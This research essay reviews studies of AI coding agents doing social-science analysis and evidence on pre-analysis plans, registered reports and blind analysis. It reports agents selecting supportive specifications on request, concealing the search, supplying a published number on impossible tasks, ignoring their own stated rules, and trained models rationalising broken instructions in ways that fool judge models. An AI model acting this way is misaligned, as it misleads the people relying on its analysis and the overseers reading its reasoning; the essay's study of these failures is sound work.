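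The experiment pushed the agents with more than a stated belief. Their personas included instructions to approach the analysis from their own perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. The prompt repeated a reminder of that perspective at the start of every round and required the agents to vary their methods. The reminders can't be the whole explanation, because round 1 also began with one and produced almost no gap. But results, reminders and less obvious specifications all accumulated over the ten rounds. Separating their effects would require running agents through the same ten rounds without showing them the results.

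### The same question with a weaker effect

A second team put the same immigration question to AI agents and found that telling an agent it held a belief had very little effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each under three prompts. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, carried out the analysis and gave a verdict on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. One prompt was neutral. Another told the agent that it believed the hypothesis and therefore supported tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

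| Agent and prompt | Average share of a run's estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that judged the hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, given the belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, given the belief | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

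The belief barely changed either agent's average estimate, but it did seem to change their methods. Claude Code included more countries, for instance, while Codex more often adjusted for stable differences between countries and for changes over time. The two agents' changes had nothing in common, and neither agent followed the methods that had led anti-immigration researchers to more negative estimates on the same data. With only 20 runs in each group, some of these changes may be noise.

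The experiment rules out a dramatic effect of belief on verdicts, but its samples are also too small to rule out a moderate one. Claude Code's support rose from 2 runs to 5, and by Fisher's exact test it would have had to reach 9 to be significant at the 5% level.

*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues), an earlier draft of the same study, describes two Claude Code runs in which the belief did affect the plan. One run wrote that it expected the hypothesis to be supported and would therefore design a test better able to detect an effect. It still returned a verdict of no support, though it pointed out that 16 of its 20 estimates were negative. The other run set a fairly easy rule for support, requiring a significant combined score and the right sign on four of the six separate outcomes. It then declared support with a p-value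 of exactly 0.050. The matching run under the neutral prompt had required four of the six outcomes to be individually significant, which the second run's results were not. This second run and its neutral counterpart both committed to a rule before seeing results, but the one with a belief chose the easier rule.

Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect partly because they measured something different. They compared two opposed beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Their headline gap also comes from the one specification that each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything an agent ran, which hides the effect of choosing which one to report. The agents also worked under different conditions, since Miao and colleagues required theirs to keep refining their analysis for ten rounds and then pick the best version. Finally,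 the two studies used different models, and newer ones may be better at resisting.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gives some support to the weaker result. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, and fixed the estimand throughout. One persona suspected that the hypothesis was false. Another was convinced that it was true, and was told that the analysis was the last piece of evidence needed for a paper in a top journal. The two differed modestly in how often they found support. Two of the three studies therefore suggest that a belief on its own affects an agent only a little. The third suggests that the effect is much larger if the agent can keep looking at results and must finally choose one. That would be worrying, since many real agents work this way, but nobody has yet varied those conditions one at a time.

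### Agents told what to find

Requests had a much larger effect, at least on some agents. In Bertran and colleagues' most cited result, changing the persona shifted the rate of support by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. This compares the sceptical persona with one ordered to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by searching exhaustively through specifications and presenting the most supportive one as the main result. In the strongest version, the agent was also told not to mention this in its report, and that the user didn't care how it reached the goal. The figure therefore measures how far an agent can push a conclusion when someone demands it, and gives little evidence of what agents do without such orders.

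The largest gap, 66 points, came from a randomised trial of whether AI help slows programmers down. Even in a randomised trial, an agent can choose how to handle outliers, zeros and differences between developers, and those choices were evidently enough to produce the gap.

Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run. It rejected between 21% and 23% of analyses from the sceptical, neutral and convinced personas, and more than half of those from the two personas that were told to find support. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejections rose from 5% under the neutral prompt to 48% under the strongest orders. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. A transcript helps an auditor catch a blatant search for support. Whether it would help against Miao and colleagues' subtler personas is unknown, because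 their reviewers saw only a summary of each specification.

In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, telling Claude Code to select supportive results raised its verdicts of support from 2 to 18. Its estimates changed far less, and Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. This describes the figures correctly but could mislead, because those estimates are all the ones a run produced. Under the neutral prompt, an average Claude Code run fitted about 53 models, of which around ten would have been significantly negative. An agent told to select support therefore had plenty of results to choose from without producing different estimates, and choosing among them is still a specification search.

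Codex also had supportive estimates to choose from, but it mostly did not describe them as support. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore reverse one agent's conclusions and barely change another's, so a test of one agent is a poor predictor of how another will respond.

Claude Code's plans complicate the case for commitment, because writing down a rule for reaching a verdict didn't protect most runs from the instruction to select support. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated a rule, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to select support, only 8 did. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to the missing rules, but three fewer rules can't account for 16 more verdicts of support. Their counts imply that none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule found support, while at least 6 of the 8 instructed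 runs with a rule did.

One possible reason is that nothing in the set-up made an agent apply the rule it had written, so its plan stated an intention without committing it to follow through. Half of the neutral runs quoted their rule when giving a verdict, but only 2 of the 20 instructed runs did. One instructed run acknowledged that its answer depended on which summary it used, then chose the more lenient summary over the test that its own main specification called for. An agent that already knew the desired answer when it wrote the rule could also choose an easy one.

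In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions to test whether coding agents would p-hack, or search through specifications for a significant result. The agents refused blunt requests but complied when the prompt presented the same search as a respectable way to explore uncertainty. Summarizing this study and Bertran and colleagues' work, Miao and colleagues say that explicit prompting can push agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or merely directional framing produces modest shifts.

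Agents complied when Bertran and colleagues presented their search as a stress test and when Alizadeh and colleagues asked for "alternative analytically defensible approaches". A careful researcher might use either phrase in good faith, because trying alternatives is also how people check that a result is robust. A robustness check reports all the alternatives, while p-hacking reports only the best one, and a refusal triggered by the word "p-hack" doesn't ensure that the agent reports them all. People who want a particular answer can quickly learn the polite phrasing, which others may use by accident, with no bad intent.

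### Bias that nobody asked for

People seldom order an agent to find support for a conclusion in ordinary use, but the agent often knows what answer they expect. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested agents in that position in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because the data were missing, and the correct response was to say so. The agents attempted each task three times.

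| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct on impossible tasks | Codex, correct on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, with an instruction to select results close to the paper's | 70% | 60% |

With only the data and code, both agents always recognised that they couldn't do the task. Once Claude Code could read the paper, it often supplied a number from it instead, without being asked to match anything. Adding the instruction then made no clear difference to Claude Code, but it lowered the rate at which Codex recognised the problem from 90% to 60%. The study reports that the instruction lowered Claude Code's rate from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper. The study used only ten tasks, and its models are older than those in the immigration study. Still, access to the expected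 answer was enough to cause Claude Code's whole decline, and people routinely give agents the relevant paper.

Copying a number is cruder than bending a causal assumption, but it shows that an agent that knows the expected result can skip the work of finding it, which is what a lock is meant to prevent. The pressure also helped Codex finish tasks. It failed to complete about 12% of all tasks with the paper alone and 0.5% with the instruction added, apparently because having a target kept it working through broken code. Hiding the goal from an agent could therefore make it less persistent.

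When agents had a neutral prompt and no published answer to copy, their verdicts were much like people's. In the immigration study, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 10% of its neutral runs and Codex in 15%, compared with 11% of the human teams. The estimates behind those verdicts differed more. In a sample of human teams, 22% of estimates were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive, while for Claude Code the figures were 19% and 4%. This imbalance isn't evidence of a motive, because it could have other explanations. The neutral prompt stated the hypothesis that immigration reduces support, which may have steered the agent, or Claude Code may just have different habits. For example, its main models usually included stocks and flows together, which none of the sampled human teams did.

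Bertran and colleagues likewise found that different language models, given the same persona, could disagree substantially about whether a hypothesis was supported. Something in how developers built these models affects their conclusions. Whether or not this counts as bias, a user can steer an analysis towards a wanted conclusion by choosing a model that tends to reach it.

The clearest evidence that training can produce motivated reasoning comes from work outside data analysis. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, to give language models a particular tendency, then instructed them to act against it. The models often followed their training instead. In their written reasoning, they gave plausible justifications for breaking the instruction and played down the harm. Smaller models acting as judges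 missed some of this motivated reasoning and were occasionally persuaded by it.

This is the closest match to motivated reasoning in people, since the conclusion comes from past rewards and the argument comes afterwards. It is also the hardest kind for a lock to deal with. Suppose a company had trained its discount agent with rewards for every offer sent, and later told it to aim only for renewals. If the agent still favoured sending offers, it could sincerely commit to the confounder graph before opening any data. A lock stops an agent from adjusting its assumptions to results, but it can't correct a preference the agent already had when it wrote the assumptions down. Howe and Carroll created the tendency on purpose in simple settings, so their work shows that training can have this effect, but not how often it does in the agents people now use.

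If written reasoning can be a justification after the fact, reading it is an unreliable way to check an agent. In 2026 researchers also reported detecting motivated reasoning from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Training a probe requires cases where someone already knows which reasoning was motivated. That is feasible when an experimenter has planted the motive, but much harder for the two agents that looked at the same negative estimate, because each gave a reason that a competent reviewer would accept.

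## Have pre-analysis plans reduced specification searching among researchers?

The largest test of whether committing to an analysis in advance reduces p-hacking comes from economics. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those also had a pre-analysis plan. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking, but preregistered trials with a plan showed less of it than those without.

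Economists can register a trial without a pre-analysis plan. The American Economic Association's registry requires only an outline of the study, and about half of researchers attach a full plan. An economist can therefore register a trial while committing to almost nothing about how to analyse it. In psychology, preregistration normally includes a plan.

### How p-hacking shows up in published results

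Brodeur and colleagues could not observe researchers trying and discarding specifications, so they looked for signs of it in the results. They converted each result to a z-statistic, which counts as significant at the 5% level if it is above 1.96. Because that threshold is only a convention, results just above it should be about as common as results just below it if researchers reported whatever they found. Adjusting analyses until they crossed the threshold would leave unusually few results just below it and unusually many just above it.

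A caliper test compares the number of results in narrow bands on either side of the significance threshold, such as z-statistics of 1.46 to 1.96 and 1.96 to 2.46. It can also adjust for differences between journals and authors. But journals that reject results just short of significance would produce the same imbalance, so the test cannot distinguish p-hacking from publication bias, the tendency to publish significant results more readily than others. It also misses bigger distortions. If a researcher keeps searching until the z-statistic reaches 4, the result falls outside both bands.

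Brodeur and colleagues also used a method by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy to estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one.

| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result is to be published |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered, with a plan | 1.38 |

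The caliper tests gave similar results at the 5% threshold. Among results near that threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in preregistered trials with a plan than in those without one, and this difference was statistically significant in four of the five versions of the test. There was no difference at the 10% threshold.

These figures are weaker support for plans than they appear, because preregistered trials without a plan look worse than unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in the full sample, trials with a plan had significantly fewer of these marginal results than preregistered trials without one, but not significantly fewer than unregistered trials. Part of the apparent benefit of plans may therefore come from something unusual about the 39 articles that registered without one. Some of the researchers may have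 wanted the credential of preregistration without the restriction of a plan, a possibility that Brodeur and colleagues leave to future research. With so few articles, the pattern could also be chance.

Researchers also choose whether to write a plan. Those who do may be more careful and would have searched less anyway, or they may be running simpler trials with fewer choices. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal and for some facts about the authors, but no dataset records how careful an author is. They warn that the link between plans and credible results might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. They also describe their analysis of plans as exploratory because they had not preregistered it.

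The finding that preregistration had no benefit needs similar caution. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers registered it before it ended. Only 29 articles reported trials registered before they started, so in most cases the researchers could have seen some data before registering. Economists' randomised trials also show fairly little p-hacking to begin with, so there is less for any safeguard to prevent.

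### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration appears to have made a much larger difference in medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result the trial was designed to measure. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

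Registering on ClinicalTrials.gov meant naming the primary outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report that measure as the primary outcome, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier 57%. This is the best evidence that registration caused the drop, though it assumes that earlier researchers chose their outcomes that way. Most of the earlier papers (23 of 30) specified a primary outcome, but readers can't tell when the researchers picked it.

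Many other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could largely rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared new treatments with effective older ones rather than a placebo, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). They also thought publication bias was unlikely, since nearly all trials of this size get published. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute also became more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves.

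Later trials also tended to use primary outcomes that are harder to improve. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest measured illness or death. Among these, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes explains little of the overall drop.

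Deaths from any cause are another check, because researchers have almost no freedom in defining death. If treatments had become less effective, fewer of the later trials should have reduced deaths, whatever the registration rules. Five of the earlier trials reduced deaths and at most one of the later trials did, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Weaker treatments therefore remain a possible explanation.

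An unpublished 2015 study of medical journals, described by Brodeur and colleagues, provides contrary evidence. Albert Fang and Macartan Humphreys compared p-values before and after the journals began to require registration and found no change near the significance cut-offs. The two results can both be right, because a researcher with a dozen outcomes to choose from can pick one that is comfortably significant. Registering the primary outcome would prevent this without changing the pattern near the threshold.

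Registration may also have had more effect on heart trials than on economics trials because it fixed more of the analysis in advance. A heart trial typically has one primary outcome, and naming it removes the choice that would help most in searching for a significant result. Economists reported about 51 test statistics per article, and a brief registry entry leaves open most of the choices behind them.

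### Journals that accept a study before its results

A Registered Report is a stricter form of commitment. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it will publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. They may make only minor changes afterwards, with the editor's approval, but they can add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

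The format limits researchers' freedom to search and removes much of their motive, since a positive result no longer improves the chance of publication. Because it does both, it is hard to say how much of any improvement comes from the plan.

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) cites this result alongside two comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, that mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies.

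| Comparison | Positive results with advance commitment | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (Registered Reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |

The gap is far smaller when the sample includes ordinary preregistration. *Preregistration in practice* also compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies, though they tended to have larger samples. In psychology, there is therefore strong evidence that Registered Reports are associated with fewer positive results, but mixed evidence about preregistration without a journal's promise to publish.

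Publication bias could explain some of the gap for Registered Reports. Suppose that 44% of all psychology studies, registered or not, produce positive results, and that journals publish all of these. For 96% of published articles to be positive, journals would have to publish only about 3% of the negative results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites more realistic rates from antidepressant trials, where 98% of positive trials but only 48% of negative ones were published. Bias of that size would raise the share of positive results from 44% to about 62%, so something else would have to explain the remaining 34 points.

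Specification searching could explain why Registered Reports have fewer positive results, but researchers could also be sending different ideas to the two formats. Someone who wants to repeat a doubtful experiment or test an unlikely hypothesis has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication of a null result. In that case, Registered Reports would have fewer positive results even if nobody searched. The figures can't separate these two explanations.

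A third possibility, that Registered Reports are poorly run studies that miss real effects, looks unlikely. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The reviewers rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty.

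It would help to compare the formats in a field where every idea was equally unlikely to be true, and parapsychology may come close. *Study preregistration* (2026) describes how psychologists were alarmed by experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future, because the methods resembled their own. Decades earlier, Martin Johnson had introduced a forerunner of Registered Reports at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared registered and unregistered papers from 17 years of that journal and concluded that the format probably helped reduce questionable practices. They call this evidence circumstantial because here too the authors chose the format.

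### Two stories from one trial in Sierra Leone

All of these comparisons are between different researchers. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel instead showed what they could have reported from the same data without a plan.

GoBifo, a programme in Sierra Leone after the civil war, gave communities cash, training and encouragement to include marginalised groups in local decisions. The participating communities were chosen at random. *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone* (Glennerster and Miguel, 2009), the pre-analysis plan for the evaluation, set out the regressions and listed the hypotheses, including that the programme would increase trust and collective action and improve local public services. When the researchers followed the plan, they found short-run gains in local economic outcomes but no evidence that the programme had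 strengthened local institutions.

The researchers had measured many different things that could count as "institutions". They showed that by selecting from these measures they could have argued either that the programme strengthened institutions or that it weakened them. For example, communities in the programme were more likely to have had someone take minutes at a meeting, but less likely to have used a tarpaulin that the researchers gave them. Either argument could have been made using only accurate numbers from a properly randomised trial.

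Miguel explains in *A pre-analysis plan example* that randomisation leaves much room for specification searching because researchers still decide which outcomes to measure, how to group them, which subgroups to examine and which variables to adjust for. Miguel and colleagues considered plans most valuable when a trial has many plausible outcomes or the researchers intend to study subgroups.

Miguel also points out that a World Bank study of the same programme had no registered plan and reached much more positive conclusions. This contrast is weaker evidence because the World Bank study was qualitative, so the two studies would probably have differed anyway. Miguel accepts that it is hard to tell whether selective reporting played a part.

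The Sierra Leone paper shows how far a specification search could have gone, but not how often researchers go that far. According to the plan, the researchers wrote it before analysing the first round of follow-up data, not before collecting them. Readers therefore have to trust that no one had already looked at the results, which is much harder for outsiders to check than the date on the plan.

### How plans fail in practice

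Many plans are too vague to prevent specification searching. Brodeur and colleagues contrast a registration that lists "health outcomes" as the primary outcome with one that lists "incidence of cardiac arrest". A researcher who registers only "health outcomes" can report almost any medical result as planned. Even so, about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight articles contained no preregistered outcome at all. Estimates matched the registration slightly more often when it was vague (74%) than when it was specific (68%), as one would expect if vague wording covers more outcomes. Judging plans by their match rate alone would therefore favor vague ones.

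There is little evidence that vaguer registrations lead to more p-hacking, though we would expect them to. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between how specific a registration was and how many results fell just above the 5% significance threshold, and only a suggestive link at the 10% threshold.

In *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner read 195 plans that researchers had registered in economics and political science between 2011 and 2016, and compared 93 of them with the papers that followed. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Ofosu and Posner found that the plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. Researchers may have become better at writing them since then.

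A precise plan helps only if researchers follow it or say where they did not. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies published in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every deviation, fifteen disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found a slightly better rate in a small sample, where 28% of papers either followed the plan or disclosed every deviation.

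Deviating from a plan can improve a study, so these figures do not measure dishonesty. Deviations do harm when they go undisclosed, because a reader who sees the badge will assume that the researchers chose the analysis before seeing the data.

Medical trials have the same problem with outcomes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked new trials in five leading medical journals against their registrations and sent the journals letters on 58 that had misreported their outcomes. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the project covered 67 trials, which left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing it, an average of more than five of each per trial. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard meant to prevent this.

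The COMPare totals include minor outcomes, and some switches were probably innocent. But if all of them were innocent, switching should not favour positive results over negative ones. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) found that trials whose primary outcome had changed in the registry were more likely to report a significant primary outcome. Researchers may have changed the outcome because of the results, but trials with changed outcomes could also differ in other ways.

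Weak plans can do harm if readers trust them. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025), a survey of experimental economists, found that researchers regard preregistered tests as more credible but disagree about how much a preregistration should cover. Brodeur and colleagues worry that a bare registration gains this credibility without restricting what researchers do. A company that advertises that its AI agent states its assumptions in advance could get the same undeserved trust, particularly if nobody compares the statement with what the agent then does. The coding agents that wrote down a rule for judging a hypothesis and then ignored it had, in effect, a plan that did not restrict them.

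### When there is no randomisation

The evidence on plans comes mostly from experiments. Brodeur and colleagues studied only randomised trials, as did Kaplan and Irvin, and according to a World Bank blog post, 63% of the plans in Ofosu and Posner's sample were for field experiments. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, which rules out confounders. Since the design secures the main causal assumption, the plan only has to specify the analysis.

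The discount agent has no such help. If it commits to the wrong causal graph, follows its plan exactly and discloses everything, none of the checks described so far would catch the mistake. The agent would not have switched outcomes or hidden deviations, and because it ran only one analysis, its result would not be especially likely to fall just above 1.96.

Researchers who work with observational data, meaning records of what happened without an experiment, are in the agent's position, but they write plans so rarely that Brodeur and colleagues did not search for any. Yet plans may be needed more in observational research than in randomised trials. Using the same method that gave 1.65 for all the randomised trials together, Brodeur and colleagues had earlier estimated that significant results were 4.72 times likelier to be published than null results in studies using instrumental variables,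 a common way of estimating effects without an experiment. Plans could remove more bias from these studies, although some of the bias comes from journals, whose editors are not bound by a researcher's plan.

Pre-analysis plans are hard to use in practice with observational data, because the data usually exist before the plan does. A trial's registration date shows that its authors committed before the trial ended, but the date on a plan for analysing old census records doesn't show whether its author had already tried the analysis. David Neumark avoided this problem in *The Employment Effects of Minimum Wages* (2001) by specifying, before the government released the employment data, how to test the effects of a rise in the US minimum wage.

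Fiona Burlig's *Improving Transparency in Observational Social Science Research* (2018) generalised the idea by identifying three situations where such a plan is credible: when researchers collect their own data, study something that has not happened yet, or need permission to use restricted data. In each, outsiders have some assurance that the researchers could not have seen the results before writing the plan. Neumark and Burlig showed that plans for observational studies are feasible, but did not measure whether they reduce specification searching. There seems to be no comparison for observational work as large as the one for economics trials.

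A company could meet Burlig's third condition fairly easily by withholding the renewal records until its agent has committed to a causal graph and an analysis. The company would then know that the agent had not fitted its graph to those records. It would still need other evidence to judge whether the graph was right, such as the date staff recorded each customer's activity.

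## Are people less biased when they judge before learning their incentive?

Researchers choose whether to write a pre-analysis plan, so comparing papers with and without one can't show what effect the plan had. A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to judge the evidence either before or after they learn which answer pays. Judging first reduces bias but leaves much of it in place.

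### A 15-cent commission

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen, 2020) tested this with people who acted as advisers. They were more likely to recommend the product that paid them a commission if they learned of the commission before assessing the products than if they learned of it afterwards. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) repeated the comparison and extended it to more than 9,000 advisers in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*

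In their experiment, the adviser recommends one of two products to a client. Each product is an urn of five balls, and the client receives the value of one ball. Product A has three $2 balls and two worth nothing. Product B is equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. Both products are worth $1.20 on average before the adviser sees one ball drawn from B. By Bayes' rule, a worthless ball raises the chance that B is bad to 75% and lowers B's average value to $1.00, while a $2 ball raises its value to about $1.33. The draw therefore always makes one product better for the client, but the adviser may earn a 15-cent commission for recommending the other.

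Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly assigned 299 advisers to see either the commission or the ball first. Everyone saw the commission on the final screen, where they made their recommendation. The table gives the share who recommended the product that paid them.

| | Saw the commission first | Saw the ball first |
|---|---|---|
| Commission and evidence favoured different products (213 advisers) | 79% | 62% |
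| Commission and evidence favoured the same product (86 advisers) | 89% | 86% |

Seeing the ball before the commission lowered the rate of self-serving advice by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 28 points). Most of these advisers still recommended the product that the evidence counted against. In a further test, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia showed the ball and the commission on one screen, and advisers behaved much as they did when they saw the commission first. This suggests that moving an AI agent's goal further down the same prompt may not reduce its bias, although the evidence comes only from people.

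### Why the order matters

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia explain the result by attention. In their model, an adviser notices the ball with probability λ, which is higher when the ball comes first. An adviser who notices an unwelcome ball can suppress it, and later recommends the paying product as if there had been no evidence. But this only works up to a point, because advisers who suppressed every unwelcome ball would have to treat a blank memory as bad news. The largest share of unwelcome evidence that an adviser can suppress is

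c × (1 − λ) / λ

up to a maximum of 1, where c depends on the commission, the adviser's scruples and how often the evidence is unwelcome. If c is 0.5, an adviser who notices half the balls can suppress half of the unwelcome ones. An adviser who notices 80% of them can suppress only an eighth.

Advisers' later beliefs fit this account only loosely. On a scale where 1 means updating on the ball as much as Bayes' rule requires, advisers who chose to see the commission first, and did, scored 0.27 for unwelcome evidence, while those who chose to see the ball first, and did, scored 0.35. But the first group also responded less to welcome evidence (0.32 against 0.44), so most of the difference looks like inattention to whatever came second. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call the evidence of deliberate suppression suggestive but weak.

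AI agents' attention works differently from people's. An agent that keeps every result in its transcript has a λ close to 1, so under the formula it can suppress almost nothing. The agents that analysed immigration data read the unwelcome estimates and then found reasons to prefer another specification. The 17-point effect is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would gain from judging before it learns its incentive, and the gain could be larger or smaller.

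### Would people choose the safer order?

In a second experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let about 5,900 advisers choose whether to see the commission or the ball first. When the choice was free, 55% of the general online sample chose to see the commission first, compared with 45% of people who reported working in finance, insurance or law. Other advisers had to give up 5 cents, a third of the commission, to get one of the two orders. Of those who had to pay to see the commission first, 41% did so, compared with 30% of those who had to pay to see the ball first.

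Some of these people seem to have understood that the order could bias them. Among the finance and legal workers who chose to see the ball first, about half said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7% of those who chose to see the commission first. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were also more likely to want to see the commission first.

Advisers got the order they wanted only 75% of the time, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the order from the kind of person who chooses it. Among those who got their choice, people who saw the commission first were 19.5 points more likely to recommend the paying product. Among those who didn't, there was no difference between the two types. The order worked in both directions:

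- Advisers who wanted the commission first were about 10 points less likely to give self-serving advice if they had to see the ball first.
- Advisers who wanted the ball first were 9 points less likely to give self-serving advice if they got their wish.

Judging before learning the incentive reduces bias even in people who would rather learn the incentive first. This is a reason to require, rather than merely offer, a lock on the outcome file until an AI agent has committed to its causal assumptions. An agent that can open the file at any time is like an adviser who can choose when to learn the incentive.

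The person who sets up the agent may also prefer the worse order, in which the agent sees its incentive first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked 498 other people to choose the order for an adviser. Of those who earned money if the adviser recommended the commissioned product, 58% had the adviser see the commission first, compared with 44% of those who earned money if the client got the better product. A firm that profits from discounts could make the same choice for its agent without telling it to favour discounts.

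### Committing to a standard

The advisers only saw the evidence earlier and did not have to commit to anything. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) comes closer to testing commitment, because some participants had to set their standards in advance. Participants judged a streetwise applicant and a formally educated one for a job as police chief. They tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the man had, but those who committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate.

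This work illustrates how people can fit a standard to a preference, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a few laboratory studies of imaginary applicants, and the preference may have changed since. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues revisited work on rationalised gender discrimination with a preregistered replication designed to test rival explanations, including that liberal participants want to favour women and that participants guess the purpose of the study. If either is right, a sample today might show no bias against women for a commitment to remove.

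Tierney and colleagues also describe childcare experiments that are much closer to choosing a causal model. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) recruited people who believed home care was better for children but intended to use day care. Participants read about studies comparing the two. Some studies assigned children at random, while others used statistical matching, which compares children from similar backgrounds. Participants favored whichever method made day care look harmless.

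These participants expected one answer but hoped for the other, and their judgements favoured the answer they hoped for. If they had also expected that answer, their preference might have been reasonable, because it can be reasonable to distrust a study that contradicts what you already know.

Charles Ebersole (2019) repeated the experiment with a large sample and asked some participants to choose the more valid method before they saw any results. Ebersole predicted that this would make them less biased toward the answer they already favoured. Tierney and colleagues report that their re-analysis of the data reproduced Ebersole's preregistered predictions about commitment. To judge whether matching is good enough, participants must judge whether it has dealt with all the confounders, which is a causal assumption. Ebersole's experiment is therefore the best human parallel to an agent that must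 choose its causal graph before seeing which action the graph supports.

### Hiding the answer in physics

Blind analysis lets physicists look at their data while they are still making choices about the analysis. A computer hides or alters the result until the analysis is final, for example by adding a secret number to the quantity they want to measure. The physicists can still look for faulty instruments and fix their code, but they can't tell whether a correction moves the result towards the value they expect. Once they agree that the analysis is finished, they reveal the real result and accept it. *Blind analysis* (2015), by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, recommends the method to other fields.

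A pre-analysis plan requires researchers to foresee problems that they may only discover in the data. Blind analysis doesn't, which would help an agent working with messy company records. But the way the results are disguised has to suit the choice the agent is making. Suppose a computer adds a secret 12 points to every estimate of the discount's effect. The discount agent then sees −13 without adjusting for activity and +17 with the adjustment, instead of −25 and +5. It can't tell whether the discount works, but it can see that adjusting for activity raises the estimate by 30 points, so an agent that wants to send discounts still knows which graph to choose.

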